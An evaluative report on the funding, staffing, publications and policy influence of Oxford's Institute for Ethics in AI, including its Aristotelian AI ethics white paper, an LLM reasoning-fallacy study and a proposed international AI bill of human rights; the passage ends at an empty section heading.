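# The track record and influence of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

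## What the Institute is and how its influence can be judged

The Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford studies the moral, legal and political questions that artificial intelligence raises. It is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but its staff also include lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. The University announced it in June 2019 as part of a gift from Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, and launched it in February 2021. Its members write books and journal articles, hold public events, build some software and produce white papers, which are reports arguing for a policy or position that the Institute publishes itself without a journal's review. The Institute says it also aims to change how governments, companies and the public deal with AI.

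### The gift and the budget

The Institute was one part of a larger humanities project funded by Stephen Schwarzman's £150 million gift to the University of Oxford. The University's 2019 announcement, *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, calls the gift the largest single donation since the Renaissance. Most of the announcement concerns a building, the Schwarzman Centre, which was to bring together seven humanities faculties (English, history, linguistics, modern languages, music, philosophy and theology) with a new library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. Schwarzman gave another £25 million in March 2022 (*£25 million uplift for Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*) and £10 million in February 2023 (*Groundbreaking ceremony and additional gift mark start of Schwarzman Centre construction*), bringing the total to £185 million. The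 building also houses the Oxford Internet Institute, a separate department.

Press reports did not always distinguish the £150m gift from the Institute's share of it. The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity* reported that only part of the money would go to the Institute, and also covered the objections to Schwarzman's politics. ITPro's headline, *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, wrongly implies that the whole gift was for AI ethics. The money also had to pay for a concert hall, so anyone who relies on that headline will judge the Institute against too large a sum.

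The Institute does not appear to publish a budget, and the University does not appear to have said how it divided the gift. By contrast, the neighbouring Oxford Internet Institute keeps a public page, *Transparency*, which describes its governance and directs readers to a list of its funding sources. Without spending figures for the Institute, outsiders cannot work out what a paper or a policy citation cost, and comparisons with other institutes have to rely on headcount.

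Some of the Institute's other sources of income can be named. The Cosmos Institute, an American non-profit, supports a laboratory and endowed a professorship. The Minderoo Foundation made a separate gift for a challenge fund, which TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, listed among the Institute's activities. In 2026 the Institute also began to offer a fee-based residential course for senior leaders, according to *Institute for Ethics in AI*, its entry in the national research-centre directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities. The core academic posts seem to have more secure funding. John Tasioulas, the first Director, told the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022 (*Interview with John Tasioulas*) that members held established positions and did not depend on "soft money", meaning short-term grants. He said the Institute had by then filled three of five planned posts at associate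 professor level or above.

### From announcement to the present

*Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* lists the seven people the University appointed in 2020: a director, two associate professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two doctoral students. Tasioulas, a philosopher of law and human rights, arrived from King's College London that October. The Institute launched publicly on 16 February 2021 with a panel discussion on AI and democracy. By March 2022 the core team had grown to eight academics and four doctoral students.

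The Institute's work widened when the University announced the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in September 2024 and launched the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme for outside fellows, in March 2025. The Institute moved into its permanent home, the Schwarzman Centre, later in 2025, more than four years after its launch.

Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025, five months after the University began investigating harassment allegations against him, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in the blog post *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025). He denies the allegations, as Leiter Reports' *Sexual harassment at Oxford* (2025) records. His successor that autumn was Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who had spent four years as a research director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder.

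It is unclear whether Harcourt's post is now permanent. In *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*, the Institute first described the job as interim, with a 12-month term that would have ended in autumn 2026. It has since dropped the word "interim" from its main pages, and the University also calls him simply "Director" in a 2026 profile, *Professor Edward Harcourt*. Neither appears to have announced a permanent appointment. He may have a longer contract, or the web editors may only have shortened the title.

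### Who works there

The Institute's current staff list, *Institute team*, names 37 people, but that total overstates its research strength. Three form the senior management: Harcourt, the Director of Research Caroline Green, and Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who helped to found the Institute. Another six are professors, associate professors or lecturers. The rest are six postdoctoral fellows, a research assistant, eight doctoral scholars, two affiliated students, two visiting fellows and nine support staff. Four of the nine support staff work in events or communications, and a fifth handles both communications and the HAI Lab's administration. That is a lot of outreach for a body of this size, and it fits the Institute's declared purpose.

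The Institute's members come from several disciplines. Of the eight doctoral scholars, three are in computer science, three in philosophy, one in law and one in population health. Several senior members also have affiliations elsewhere in the University. Ignacio Cofone, who works on the regulation of AI, belongs to the Faculty of Law, and the sociologist Ekaterina Hertog holds a joint post with the Oxford Internet Institute. Turnover has been high. Of the five people whom the University named in 2020, only the philosopher Carissa Véliz is still listed there. Much of the early work was done by people who have since left, which matters when judging the Institute's track record.

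The Accelerator Fellowship Programme works differently from the rest of the Institute. Green leads it, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation helps to fund it, and its stated aim is to influence AI regulation, industry practice and public awareness, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme*. The first four fellows were already well known: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; the legal scholar Cass Sunstein; Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI systems; and Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee. The Institute's *Fellows* list now has fifteen names, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Others come from charities and the arts.

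In *Join us*, its guidance for 2026/27 applicants, the Institute offers fellows £2,000 a month for 6 or 12 months. They can spend most of that time at home, with short visits to Oxford. They are not University employees, have no supervisor and don't have to work a fixed number of hours. A cohort of four on full-year terms would therefore cost at most £96,000 in stipends, before travel and any project costs. The guidance's list of what counts as impact includes policy changes and new technical products, but also "strategic networks and alliances". That is a generous definition, since an alliance is normally a means to something else.

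The HAI Lab, which is unrelated to Stanford University's similarly named institute, tries to turn philosophical ideas into working software. Philipp Koralus, the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI, directs it. The University's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab* describes the plan as a "philosophy-to-code pipeline" that makes concepts such as reason or autonomy precise enough to program and releases the results as open-source code. According to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *The Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab)*, one current project is a Python package for Koralus's theory of reasoning as a way of answering questions, and another tests large language models for human-like patterns of reasoning. Several of the lab's associates work elsewhere, including at the chip company Nvidia and at universities in Birmingham and Chemnitz.

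### What the Institute set out to do

It is fairest to judge the Institute first by the aims it chose for itself. Its mission page, *About the Institute*, commits it to interdisciplinary research on AI ethics, including safety and governance, and to presenting that research so that the public understands AI better. The Institute also promises to connect the work to government, business and charities "to make a real difference in the world beyond the academy". Its model is medical ethics, and it argues that philosophers made a major contribution to that field 40 years ago. The University had made the same comparison in 2019.

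Tasioulas gave a more philosophical account in the 2022 interview. He wanted to bring the rigour of the humanities to a public discussion of AI that he thought was dominated by technocratic thinking or by cynicism about reasoned argument. He saw medical ethics as an example but also as a warning, because it tends to turn into committee work when cut off from philosophy. Asked what success would look like, he hoped for some contribution to "a genuine democratic culture both at home and abroad", in which informed citizens deliberate about AI and other great dangers. He added that philosophers have no authority to settle these questions themselves.

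This ideal is attractive but nearly useless as a yardstick, because no one could show that a few dozen people in Oxford had strengthened democratic culture or failed to. But the interview also includes goals that people can check: filling the five posts, drawing good graduate students into the field, building a network with other philosophy departments, and starting an annual summer academy for decision-makers. Harcourt's stated plans focus more on practice. When he was appointed, the Institute announced that he would build relationships with government and private enterprise so that its research has "the real-world impact it deserves".

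### From output to effect

Judging such claims requires distinguishing between output, uptake and effect. Suppose a researcher writes a white paper arguing that employers should tell job applicants when software has rejected them. The white paper is an output. If a ministry quotes it a year later in guidance to employers, that is uptake, because someone outside the institute has used the work. There is an effect only if employers then tell applicants, and some people whom the software wrongly rejected are reconsidered. Most white papers get little or no uptake, and employers ignore plenty of guidance.

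Even if every step succeeds, the institute may not deserve the credit. For example, a trade union may have campaigned for the same rule for years, and the ministry may have already drafted it before it looked for an Oxford source to quote. The white paper would then have been quoted without changing anything. To solve this problem of attribution, one needs to know what would have happened without the white paper, which is rarely clear from documents.

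Assigning credit to the Institute is also difficult because its people hold several posts. When it launched in 2021, the University listed Véliz's book *Privacy is Power* among the Institute's achievements to date, in *AI and Democracy Event Launches Institute for Ethics in AI* (2021). Yet the book was one of The Economist's books of the year for 2020, and when the University announced her appointment that year, Véliz was still a research fellow at two other Oxford centres. She must have done much of the work before the Institute had a Director. Similarly, in its statement on the move to the Schwarzman Centre, the Institute cited Shadbolt's seat on the UK Government's Council for Science and Technology as a link between its work and national policy, but he also chairs the Open Data Institute, heads an Oxford college and has had a long career in computer science. A reasonable rule is to credit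 the Institute with work that people did while they held posts there, or with its money, and to treat their other achievements as evidence of whom it can attract.

The way the Accelerator Fellowship Programme selects projects makes it even harder to attribute results to the Institute. The Institute asks for projects "already on a clear path to creating meaningful impact", with partners in place or at least identified. This is a sensible use of a small stipend, but it means that a successful fellow might well have succeeded without Oxford.

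Much of the readily available evidence of the Institute's influence comes from the Institute itself or the University, which have reason to list successes and leave out white papers that went unread. The Institute says the fellowship programme "actively enhances the quality, reach, relevance and influence of public discourse", but offers no measure of any of these. The numbers it does give tend to count activity. For example, 150 people attended its summit on AI in social care in March 2025, and a minister addressed them, but attendance is little evidence of what anyone did afterwards. Even outside listings need some caution, because Mapping the Arts and Humanities invites organisations to add themselves and its entries may rest on what the organisations supplied. Better evidence comes from people with no stake in the Institute's reputation, such as a parliamentary committee that cites a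 paper or a critic who attacks it.

Philosophy can also take decades to have an influence. The HAI Lab's classic example is Bertrand Russell's work on the nature of mathematical knowledge, which eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer. Russell published his main books on the subject between 1903 and 1913, and Turing's paper appeared in 1936. On that timescale, it is far too early to judge an institute that launched in 2021. But the same argument could excuse any lack of results. The lab chose its examples from philosophy that turned out to matter, and the many philosophers whose work led nowhere could have asked for patience on the same grounds.

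Different kinds of work should be judged by different standards. Five years is long enough to see whether other scholars have taken up a book on the foundations of ethics, but not to see much more. If a white paper on a current policy question has had no visible influence within a year or two, it probably never will. Slow results are hard to excuse in the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, because the Institute tells applicants that it does not want early-stage proposals and requires them to set out in advance how they will achieve and measure their impact.

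## What the Institute has published

### Which works count

This report credits publications to the Institute according to the post the author held when writing. Works that staff wrote while the Institute employed them count in full. Works by affiliates whose main post is in another department or university count in part, because that employer has at least as good a claim to them. Works by visiting fellows count least.

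The rule excludes two well-known books, which makes the list less impressive but fairer. Véliz's *Privacy Is Power*, which argues that personal data gives power to whoever collects it, appears next to her name on the Institute for Ethics in AI's staff list, but it was published in 2020, before the Institute launched. *Imperfect Oracle*, about what AI can and cannot do, is by Cass Sunstein, a fellow of the Institute. He is a Harvard law professor and a prolific author who would very probably have written the book without Oxford.

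Work by people with secondary affiliations is the hardest to attribute. Outsiders can't tell, for example, how much of Hertog's or Cofone's work to credit to the Institute and how much to their other departments. Short visits are easier to judge. The staff list includes the philosopher David Thorstad as a visiting fellow for one term in 2026, and his stay will probably have little influence on anything he publishes that year.

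### AI Ethics with Aristotle

The Institute's most ambitious philosophical statement is a June 2024 white paper, *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, in which Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that Aristotle's approach to ethics is the best available framework for dealing with AI. Tasioulas was then the Institute's Director, and Josiah Ober is a classicist and political scientist at Stanford. They thank six organisations for support, including the Institute and Stanford HAI, so the paper is at most partly Oxford's. But some of its ideas took shape at the Institute. Ober presented an early version of the argument about slavery in a 2022 Institute lecture, *Ethics in AI with Aristotle*. As Director, Tasioulas had also sketched a "humanistic" AI ethics, with many values instead of one, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

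Ober and Tasioulas start the paper by arguing that AI doesn't leave ethics with a blank slate. They think the necessary ideas exist but people have neglected them. Those who believe in the blank slate tend to feel helpless, because technology seems to race ahead while moral thought has nothing to offer. The paper takes the same view of law, and proposes first finding out how far existing rules on intellectual property, administrative decisions and human rights can be applied to AI. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, had said that legislators must "start from scratch". Ober and Tasioulas point out that horses also changed human history without anyone needing a separate "law of the horse".

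The authors then turn to Aristotle's account of human nature. For Aristotle, humans are social animals that reason and communicate, and a good life consists largely in using these capacities well, in the company of others. Someone could therefore have every preference satisfied and still live badly. Goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure can't be added up on a common scale, and two communities can balance them differently without either being wrong. This conflicts with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. The authors accuse Stuart Russell in particular, who has since become a fellow of the Institute, of assuming uncritically that morality means satisfying preferences.

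Ober and Tasioulas hold that, because nobody flourishes alone, a political community exists to give all its members the conditions for a good life. They conclude that it must be a democracy, and a much more participatory one than any large state has now. They keep Aristotle's framework but reject as gross mistakes his doubts about democracy and his exclusion of women and slaves from citizenship.

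The account of AI as an "intelligent tool" follows from this. If a good life consists in doing things, a machine that does them for us is not automatically a benefit. The authors' main example is work. A universal basic income could replace lost wages, but not the achievement, friendship and self-esteem people get from their jobs. Games could not fill the gap either, because their aims, such as getting a ball into a hole, are usually trivial, whereas a nurse or a plumber does something worth doing. The authors would gladly let machines take over dangerous or degrading tasks. In politics, they would use AI to draw random samples of citizens for advisory councils, to explain the same information to each citizen in a form that suits them, and to measure how strongly people support a proposal.

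The argument about slavery is the most original part. Aristotle claimed that some people had enough reason to follow instructions but not enough to choose their own ends, and that others could therefore justly use them as tools. He also admitted that an observer could not tell these "natural slaves" from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas relate this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They argue that a machine that cannot judge ends is properly a tool, but one that could reason as we do would probably have moral status, and anyone who used it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake. They conclude that nobody should try to build AGI.

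The argument then depends on which kind of machine we have, and the paper's answer is now dated. It describes GPT-4 and its contemporaries as lacking anything like common sense and prone to errors that no normal person would make, which is much harder to maintain about the systems of late 2026. Ober and Tasioulas were already being careful in 2024. *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, their May preview on the Institute's blog, denied a human nature to any system that "might be developed" in the foreseeable future. The June version narrowed this to any system "likely to be developed" and explicitly declined to rule out human-like reasoning in the longer run. If machines do come close to such reasoning, the advice to treat them as tools will no longer apply, and it will be too late to follow the remaining advice, which is not to build them.

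The paper is weaker on catastrophic risk. Ober and Tasioulas call the worry "seriously over-hyped" compared with injustice, job losses and damage to democracy, partly because they think a true AGI would hardly be so morally obtuse as to kill everyone to make paper clips. But this builds moral understanding into the definition of AGI. Their own paper borrows Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom and mere cleverness, which finds effective means to any goal. Russell and others fear a very clever machine without wisdom, which would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as AGI.

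### Objections to the Aristotelian view

The philosopher Alexander Pruss has raised the deepest problem, although he does not mention the white paper. In *Aristotelianism and transformative technology*, Pruss (2025) argues that an organism's nature sets out how it should live in its own niche, so we don't expect a bat's nature to include instructions for flying in weightless conditions. Technology has taken humans far from the environment in which they evolved. Cities, writing and instant global communication have changed the core of social life, and human nature may include no sensible guidance on living with them. On this view, an Aristotelian ought to avoid such technologies, live in the country and mostly talk to a few neighbours. Pruss's own solution is theological. He suggests that God, unlike evolution, could foresee the internet and could have given us a nature suited to it.

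This objection directly challenges the claim that ethics need not start afresh, and the theological answer doesn't help readers who don't share the belief. The white paper does contain material for a secular reply. Ober and Tasioulas draw on history, art, law and philosophy as well as biology in their account of human nature, and they call that account provisional and open to revision. Pruss's first example also helps them, because Aristotle thought that humans were by nature creatures of the city. But if we revise our idea of human nature each time a technology changes how we live, that idea becomes a poor standard for judging the technology.

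Brendan McCord, who chairs the Cosmos Institute, raised a more political objection. His institute helped fund the white paper, and he spoke at the conference in Athens that presented it. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he accepts that AI is a tool and that Aristotle has much to teach about its proper use. But he complains that both Aristotle and the conference's hosts "mischaracterize a market order" that has given people modern medicine, leisure and freedom from drudgery. He fears a soft despotism in which centralised power, including the power to regulate AI, leaves people passive.

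The disagreement is partly about history. Ober and Tasioulas rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brought shared prosperity only when societies pushed it away from serving a narrow elite. McCord gives most of the credit for that prosperity to free exchange and the rule of law. Ober and Tasioulas are less hostile to markets than he suggests, since they want markets to have a place in their framework, but they say little about how markets produce the goods they value. They do not appear to have answered him in print.

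Three other philosophers, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025), doubt in *Virtue in the Machine* that Aristotle can guide engineers. Their example is border-control software, which may have to weigh national security against the duty to protect asylum seekers. Because the software cannot deliberate as a virtuous official would, its designers have to fix its goals in advance, and an ethics that relies on judgement in each case gives them little help. The three philosophers would still use Aristotelian standards to design low-risk systems and to evaluate high-risk ones after deployment. Their argument does not refute the white paper, which also denies that machines can have virtues, but it does show how much work is left for an official who has to write the specification.

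### Books and papers by staff

Unlike her first, Véliz's second book for a general audience, *Prophecy* (2026), meets the counting rule. It is about the power of prediction from ancient oracles to AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI, and she gave a TED talk warning about that power. The subject follows from *Privacy Is Power*, since companies collect personal data largely to predict what people will do.

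The legal and social research is more specialised. Cofone has proposed a framework for regulating "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. He also works on nonmaterial harm from AI, which is harm without injury or financial loss, such as a loss of privacy. In one paper, Green challenges current thinking about AI in the care of older people, and her wider research is on human rights in health and social care. Keri Grieman, a postdoctoral fellow in law, has written *Law, Death, and Robots*, a book on regulating AI in high-risk civil uses.

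*As If Human* (2024), by Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, is closer to the white paper, which quotes it with approval. They argue that machines can simulate any virtue without having it. Unlike a soldier, a robot that defuses a bomb is not brave, because it feels no pain and does not fear death. They think this distinction will matter more as the simulation improves.

Koralus has the most unified research programme. In *Reason and Inquiry* (2023) he set out the "erotetic" theory, from the Greek for questioning, which holds that people reason by trying to answer questions. They keep a few possible answers in mind and drop any that seem not to fit new information. This is efficient, but people sometimes drop an answer too early. Koralus proved mathematically that such reasoning approaches the standards of rationality if the reasoner asks enough further questions. The book predates the HAI Lab, so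 only the work he has since built on it counts as the lab's.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) extends this interest in questions to human agency. He wants AI agents to support decentralised truth-seeking instead of centralised digital rhetoric, so that they help users inquire for themselves rather than steer them towards conclusions someone else has chosen. The works he discusses include *Nudge* (2008), in which Sunstein and Richard Thaler defended gently steering people's choices. The Institute therefore has a professor and a fellow with quite different instincts about what AI should do for its users.

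### A technical paper from the HAI Lab

The lab has also tested the erotetic theory on language models, in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). All five authors list the lab and the Institute as an affiliation. One also lists the Oxford Internet Institute, and another the University of Birmingham.

A card puzzle shows the kind of error they were looking for. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? In earlier research, about 60% of people said yes. But she might not, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is the true one. According to the theory, people hear "king", match it to the first possibility and discard the second.

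The researchers used the lab's open-source package, PyETR, to generate 400 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and kept 383 after checks. They presented the problems as short stories, such as one about an alchemist studying strange substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were those the theory predicts humans will make (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect). When the researchers reversed the order of the premises, many models committed fewer fallacies, as people do.

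*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, argued that models trained on human text might copy human failures as well as successes. It found that the theory predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. It tested only OpenAI's GPT family, so the later study improves on it by covering a wider range of models.

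The result is interesting but modest. Every problem was designed as a trap, so the experiment reveals little about how well models reason in general. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about causes. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, are now old, and the researchers limited the reasoning models' thinking time. The method should last longer, because the software can produce problems that are not in any model's training data.

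### What citations can and cannot show

The Institute's citation count depends heavily on whom one includes. Adding up the lifetime citations of everyone on its staff list would probably reflect Shadbolt's long career in computer science more than anything else. Including the fellows would bring in Russell's textbook and Sunstein's *Nudge*, which both came out years before the Institute existed. A fair total would cover only works that staff wrote while employed there, and most of those are too recent to have gathered many citations. Journal databases also tend to miss white papers and books for general readers, which make up a good part of the Institute's output.

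A citation count also doesn't measure how the citing author used the work. *Aristotle's Original Idea* (2025), a paper about logic and AI, refers readers to the white paper in a footnote on Aristotle's role in AI ethics but doesn't discuss its argument. Gounaris and colleagues engage with the Aristotelian approach at length, but instead of the white paper they cite a 2021 lecture by Tasioulas and a 2019 article that predates his post at the Institute. Pruss's challenge is a blog post, which citation databases would rarely include, and it cites nobody. A citation count for the white paper would therefore include the footnote but neither of the two serious challenges.

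## Its traces in policy and in public debate on generative AI

The Institute's best-documented attempt to change policy is a proposal for an international AI bill of human rights. Yuval Shany, one of the first four Accelerator fellows, published it as a white paper in November 2025. On 6 October 2026 the 47-member UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights. The Institute had held a summit on the same subject the day before. The timing suggests that the white paper influenced the resolution, but confirming this would require comparing the two texts.

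### What Shany proposed

Shany (2025) argues in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that existing human rights law covers much of the harm AI can do but leaves gaps. Most international documents on AI state general principles or lay down technical rules, and the technical rules rarely use the language of universal rights. He wants something between the two. At a discussion in London in July 2025, described by Rivers in *London Consultations*, he said the EU's AI Act was too specific to work as a human rights framework and objected that it exempts national security. He also said the Council of Europe's convention on AI was too general to give practical guidance.

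The white paper proposes seven rights:

1. **Access to AI.** People could use systems that are reasonably available and cleared for use, with a choice between them where several exist. States could phase this in as their resources allow.
2. **Privacy.** Protection would run from the collection of data to the sensitive facts that a system infers about someone. Consent would not excuse serious harm, and states should ban the most intrusive surveillance, such as the kind that feeds social scoring.
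3. **Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness.** This would reach beyond the groups that discrimination law traditionally protects, because software can sort people by proxies that look innocent. Some profiling would stay lawful.
4. **Transparency and explainability.** People would be entitled to know when an algorithm is in use, what data it relies on, and whether they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Important decisions would require fuller disclosure.
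5. **Freedom from algorithmic manipulation.** The right would cover techniques that deceive people or exploit their weaknesses. It would leave room for milder influence, such as a campaign to reduce smoking.
6. **A human decision and human contact.** People could opt out of fully automated decisions on matters such as immigration status, welfare or credit. They would also keep human contact in sensitive relationships, such as that between doctor and patient.
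7. **Accountability.** Victims would have a remedy for harm even when a long chain of companies had built and run the system.

Privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a remedy already exist in treaties, so Shany mainly adapts them. The fifth and sixth rights go further than existing law. Treaties protect freedom of thought absolutely, but he reads that as a ban on controlling someone's mind, and most manipulation only influences it. There is also little human rights law on whether a person may insist on dealing with another person.

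Shany accepts that it may be technically impossible to explain well how a system reached its output. Governments would then have to choose between giving up the system and using it unexplained, so the right to an explanation is weakest where the software is hardest to understand. The right to a human decision is also limited, because an effective appeal to a human can satisfy it. A welfare office could let software refuse a claim if the claimant could then appeal effectively to a person. But Shany thinks criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions should not rely exclusively on an algorithm, even with consent.

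For now, Shany recommends "soft law", a non-binding declaration. This makes agreement easier and largely postpones the question of how rights designed to restrain states could bind technology companies. It would also leave a person harmed by a company's product with little to enforce. Shany hopes that clearer standards would help companies write better human rights policies and help campaigners hold them to account. He acknowledges that many human rights specialists dislike new rights because they fear "rights inflation".

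The Institute deserves a real share of the credit for the white paper. Shany did the research during his fellowship, and the Accelerator Fellowship Programme coordinated consultations with human rights centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. The consultations may have affected the result. In London, Shany was still advocating a separate right to data integrity to protect against deepfakes, whereas the final list covers deepfakes under transparency. But the consultations followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't trace any change to a particular meeting.

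Shany was already working on the subject before his Oxford fellowship began. He had published *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (2023) while at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and a European Research Council grant for his group's work on digital human rights also supported the white paper. He would probably have written something similar without Oxford, but perhaps without consulting people on three continents.

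### How the resolution compares

Shany summarised the resolution for the Institute's blog in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026). Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored the resolution, and the Council adopted it without a vote. It has a long preamble giving the background and reasons, followed by 23 operative paragraphs. Shany calls it the first detailed Council resolution concerned only with AI's effects on human rights, although the Council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

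The table compares each of the seven rights with the nearest language in the preamble, as Shany summarises it, and with an older source for the same idea. The two covenants are the UN's main human rights treaties, both from 1966.

| Right in the white paper | Nearest language in the preamble | Older source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Digital divides; technology transfer and open models for developing countries | Right to benefit from scientific progress, in the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights |
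| Privacy | Right to privacy | Covenant on civil and political rights |
| Freedom from bias | Non-discrimination, including profiling | Covenant on civil and political rights |
| Transparency and explainability | "Transparency and explainability" | Council resolution of 2023 |
| Freedom from manipulation | Freedom of opinion; "human agency" | Freedom of thought and opinion, which covers only part of it |
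| Human decision and contact | "Meaningful human oversight" | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics; EU data protection law |
| Accountability | "Accountability"; "access to effective remedies" | Right to an effective remedy, in the covenant on civil and political rights |

The two texts overlap a good deal, but mostly on ideas that the UN already had. Shany's more unusual proposals have the weakest counterparts. "Human oversight" may only mean that an official supervises a system, which gives the person affected no right to a human decision. The preamble's language on access is largely about developing countries, whereas Shany's right belongs primarily to individuals. If the drafters had worked from the white paper, more of its distinctive ideas would probably appear in the preamble.

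The sources that Shany lists from the preamble don't include the white paper either. They are all UN material: the two covenants, the UN's principles on business and human rights, the Global Digital Compact, a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, earlier Council resolutions and UNESCO's recommendations. Council resolutions seldom cite academic work, so a diplomat could still have used the white paper without acknowledgement. But the older texts are enough to explain the shared vocabulary. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation already had principles on privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and accountability.

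The Council had already called for the "adequate explainability" of AI-supported decisions in its 2023 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, according to eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea led the negotiations. GPD (2023), a civil-society group that works on digital policy, reported that these states had themselves chosen to focus on AI. GPD also followed the talks closely and gave informal written input. Comparable written input from the Institute to the sponsors of Resolution 63/15 would be much better evidence of influence than a similarity in wording.

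Others had also been pressing the Council on AI. In April 2024 the ambassadors of The Gambia, Luxembourg and the Republic of Korea circulated *Human Rights* (2024), an informal discussion paper on how the Council could promote a human rights-based approach to AI. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) argued for a comprehensive framework under international law in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*. They presented it at a Council side event in Geneva in March 2025, eight months before Shany's white paper came out. If outside scholars did influence the resolution, Shany's paper is only one possible source of that influence.

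The summit can hardly have affected the text. States were already bringing competing AI proposals to the Council when the session opened on 7 September 2026, four weeks before the summit, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). A Swiss government statement, reposted by Ziegler (2026) in *The impact of AI on human rights*, confirms that AI was a focus of the whole session. Diplomats usually negotiate such a text for weeks, and the speeches in Oxford came only on the eve of its adoption. Shany doesn't suggest that the summit influenced the text, and introduces the coincidence of dates with the word "incidentally".

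South Korea is a more promising place to look for the white paper's influence. Shany presented the paper in Tokyo, Singapore and Seoul in January 2026, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany extends global dialogue on an International AI bill*. One of the lectures was at the National Diplomatic Academy, which trains South Korea's diplomats. South Korea had helped lead the 2023 resolution and had co-written the 2024 discussion paper, so he was speaking to people with some say in the matter. That earlier work also means the country's interest didn't depend on the white paper. The lecture shows that the argument reached a relevant audience, but it would take a statement or a draft from Korean officials to show that they used it.

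Shany's verdict on the resolution also counts against a strong claim of influence. He calls it "a welcome development" but says that it "falls short in several ways". Judging by his white paper, one of these is probably its generality. He complained there that international documents on AI tend to stay at the level of general principles, and much of the preamble does just that. He also asked for a list of specific rights, each with its scope and limits, but the preamble instead names existing rights that AI may threaten.

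Shany and the Council drew on the same body of ideas, and his white paper contributed to a discussion that states had begun years earlier. It may have helped some diplomats think through the problem, but nothing in the wording, citations or timing shows that it changed the resolution.

### Other traces in policy

The strongest trace would be an adopted text that relied on the Institute's work, and Resolution 63/15 is not one. Formal evidence to the UK Parliament ranks next, because it puts an argument on record before people who will make recommendations. But almost anyone can send written evidence to a select committee, and committees publish most of what they accept. A submission by a member of the Institute therefore counts as output rather than influence until a committee's report relies on it. An invitation to testify in person is slightly stronger evidence of influence, since the committee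 has chosen the witness.

Consultations are even weaker evidence of influence. The UK government received more than 11,500 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025. The dispute was over whether developers should need permission to train models on books, music and pictures, and most of the creative industries had strong views on it. With so many people arguing the same side, no one could credit the Institute's work on copyright with a change in policy unless the change reflected something very specific to that work, such as a clause or an argument that no one else had put forward.

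An advisory seat shows that a government wanted someone's advice and gives that person regular access to decision-makers. But the advice is often private and usually collective, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the government took it. Nigel Shadbolt's seat on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, is the Institute's clearest link of this kind in Britain, though his wider career may explain it. Tasioulas's role as an adviser on AI in Greece is easier to connect with Oxford, where his job was AI ethics.

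The Institute's most prominent event abroad was also in Greece. More than 440 people, including the Greek prime minister, attended its 2024 conference in Athens on Aristotle and AI. Philosophy institutes rarely get a head of government to attend such a discussion, but his presence may have owed something to Tasioulas's existing ties with the government, and it shows access rather than influence.

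The work on social care deals with a narrower problem and may have a better chance of practical effect. In March 2024 the Guardian reported that a pilot study at Oxford had found some British care providers using chatbots such as ChatGPT to write care plans. Caroline Green warned that staff who typed in personal details could breach confidentiality, and that carers could do harm by following a faulty plan. She also thought faster paperwork might let staff update the plans more often. A regulator could quite easily turn this into guidance on what staff may enter and who must check the result. The minister's speech at the Institute's care summit a year later shows that the subject had at least reached government.

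### Chatbots, care and the press

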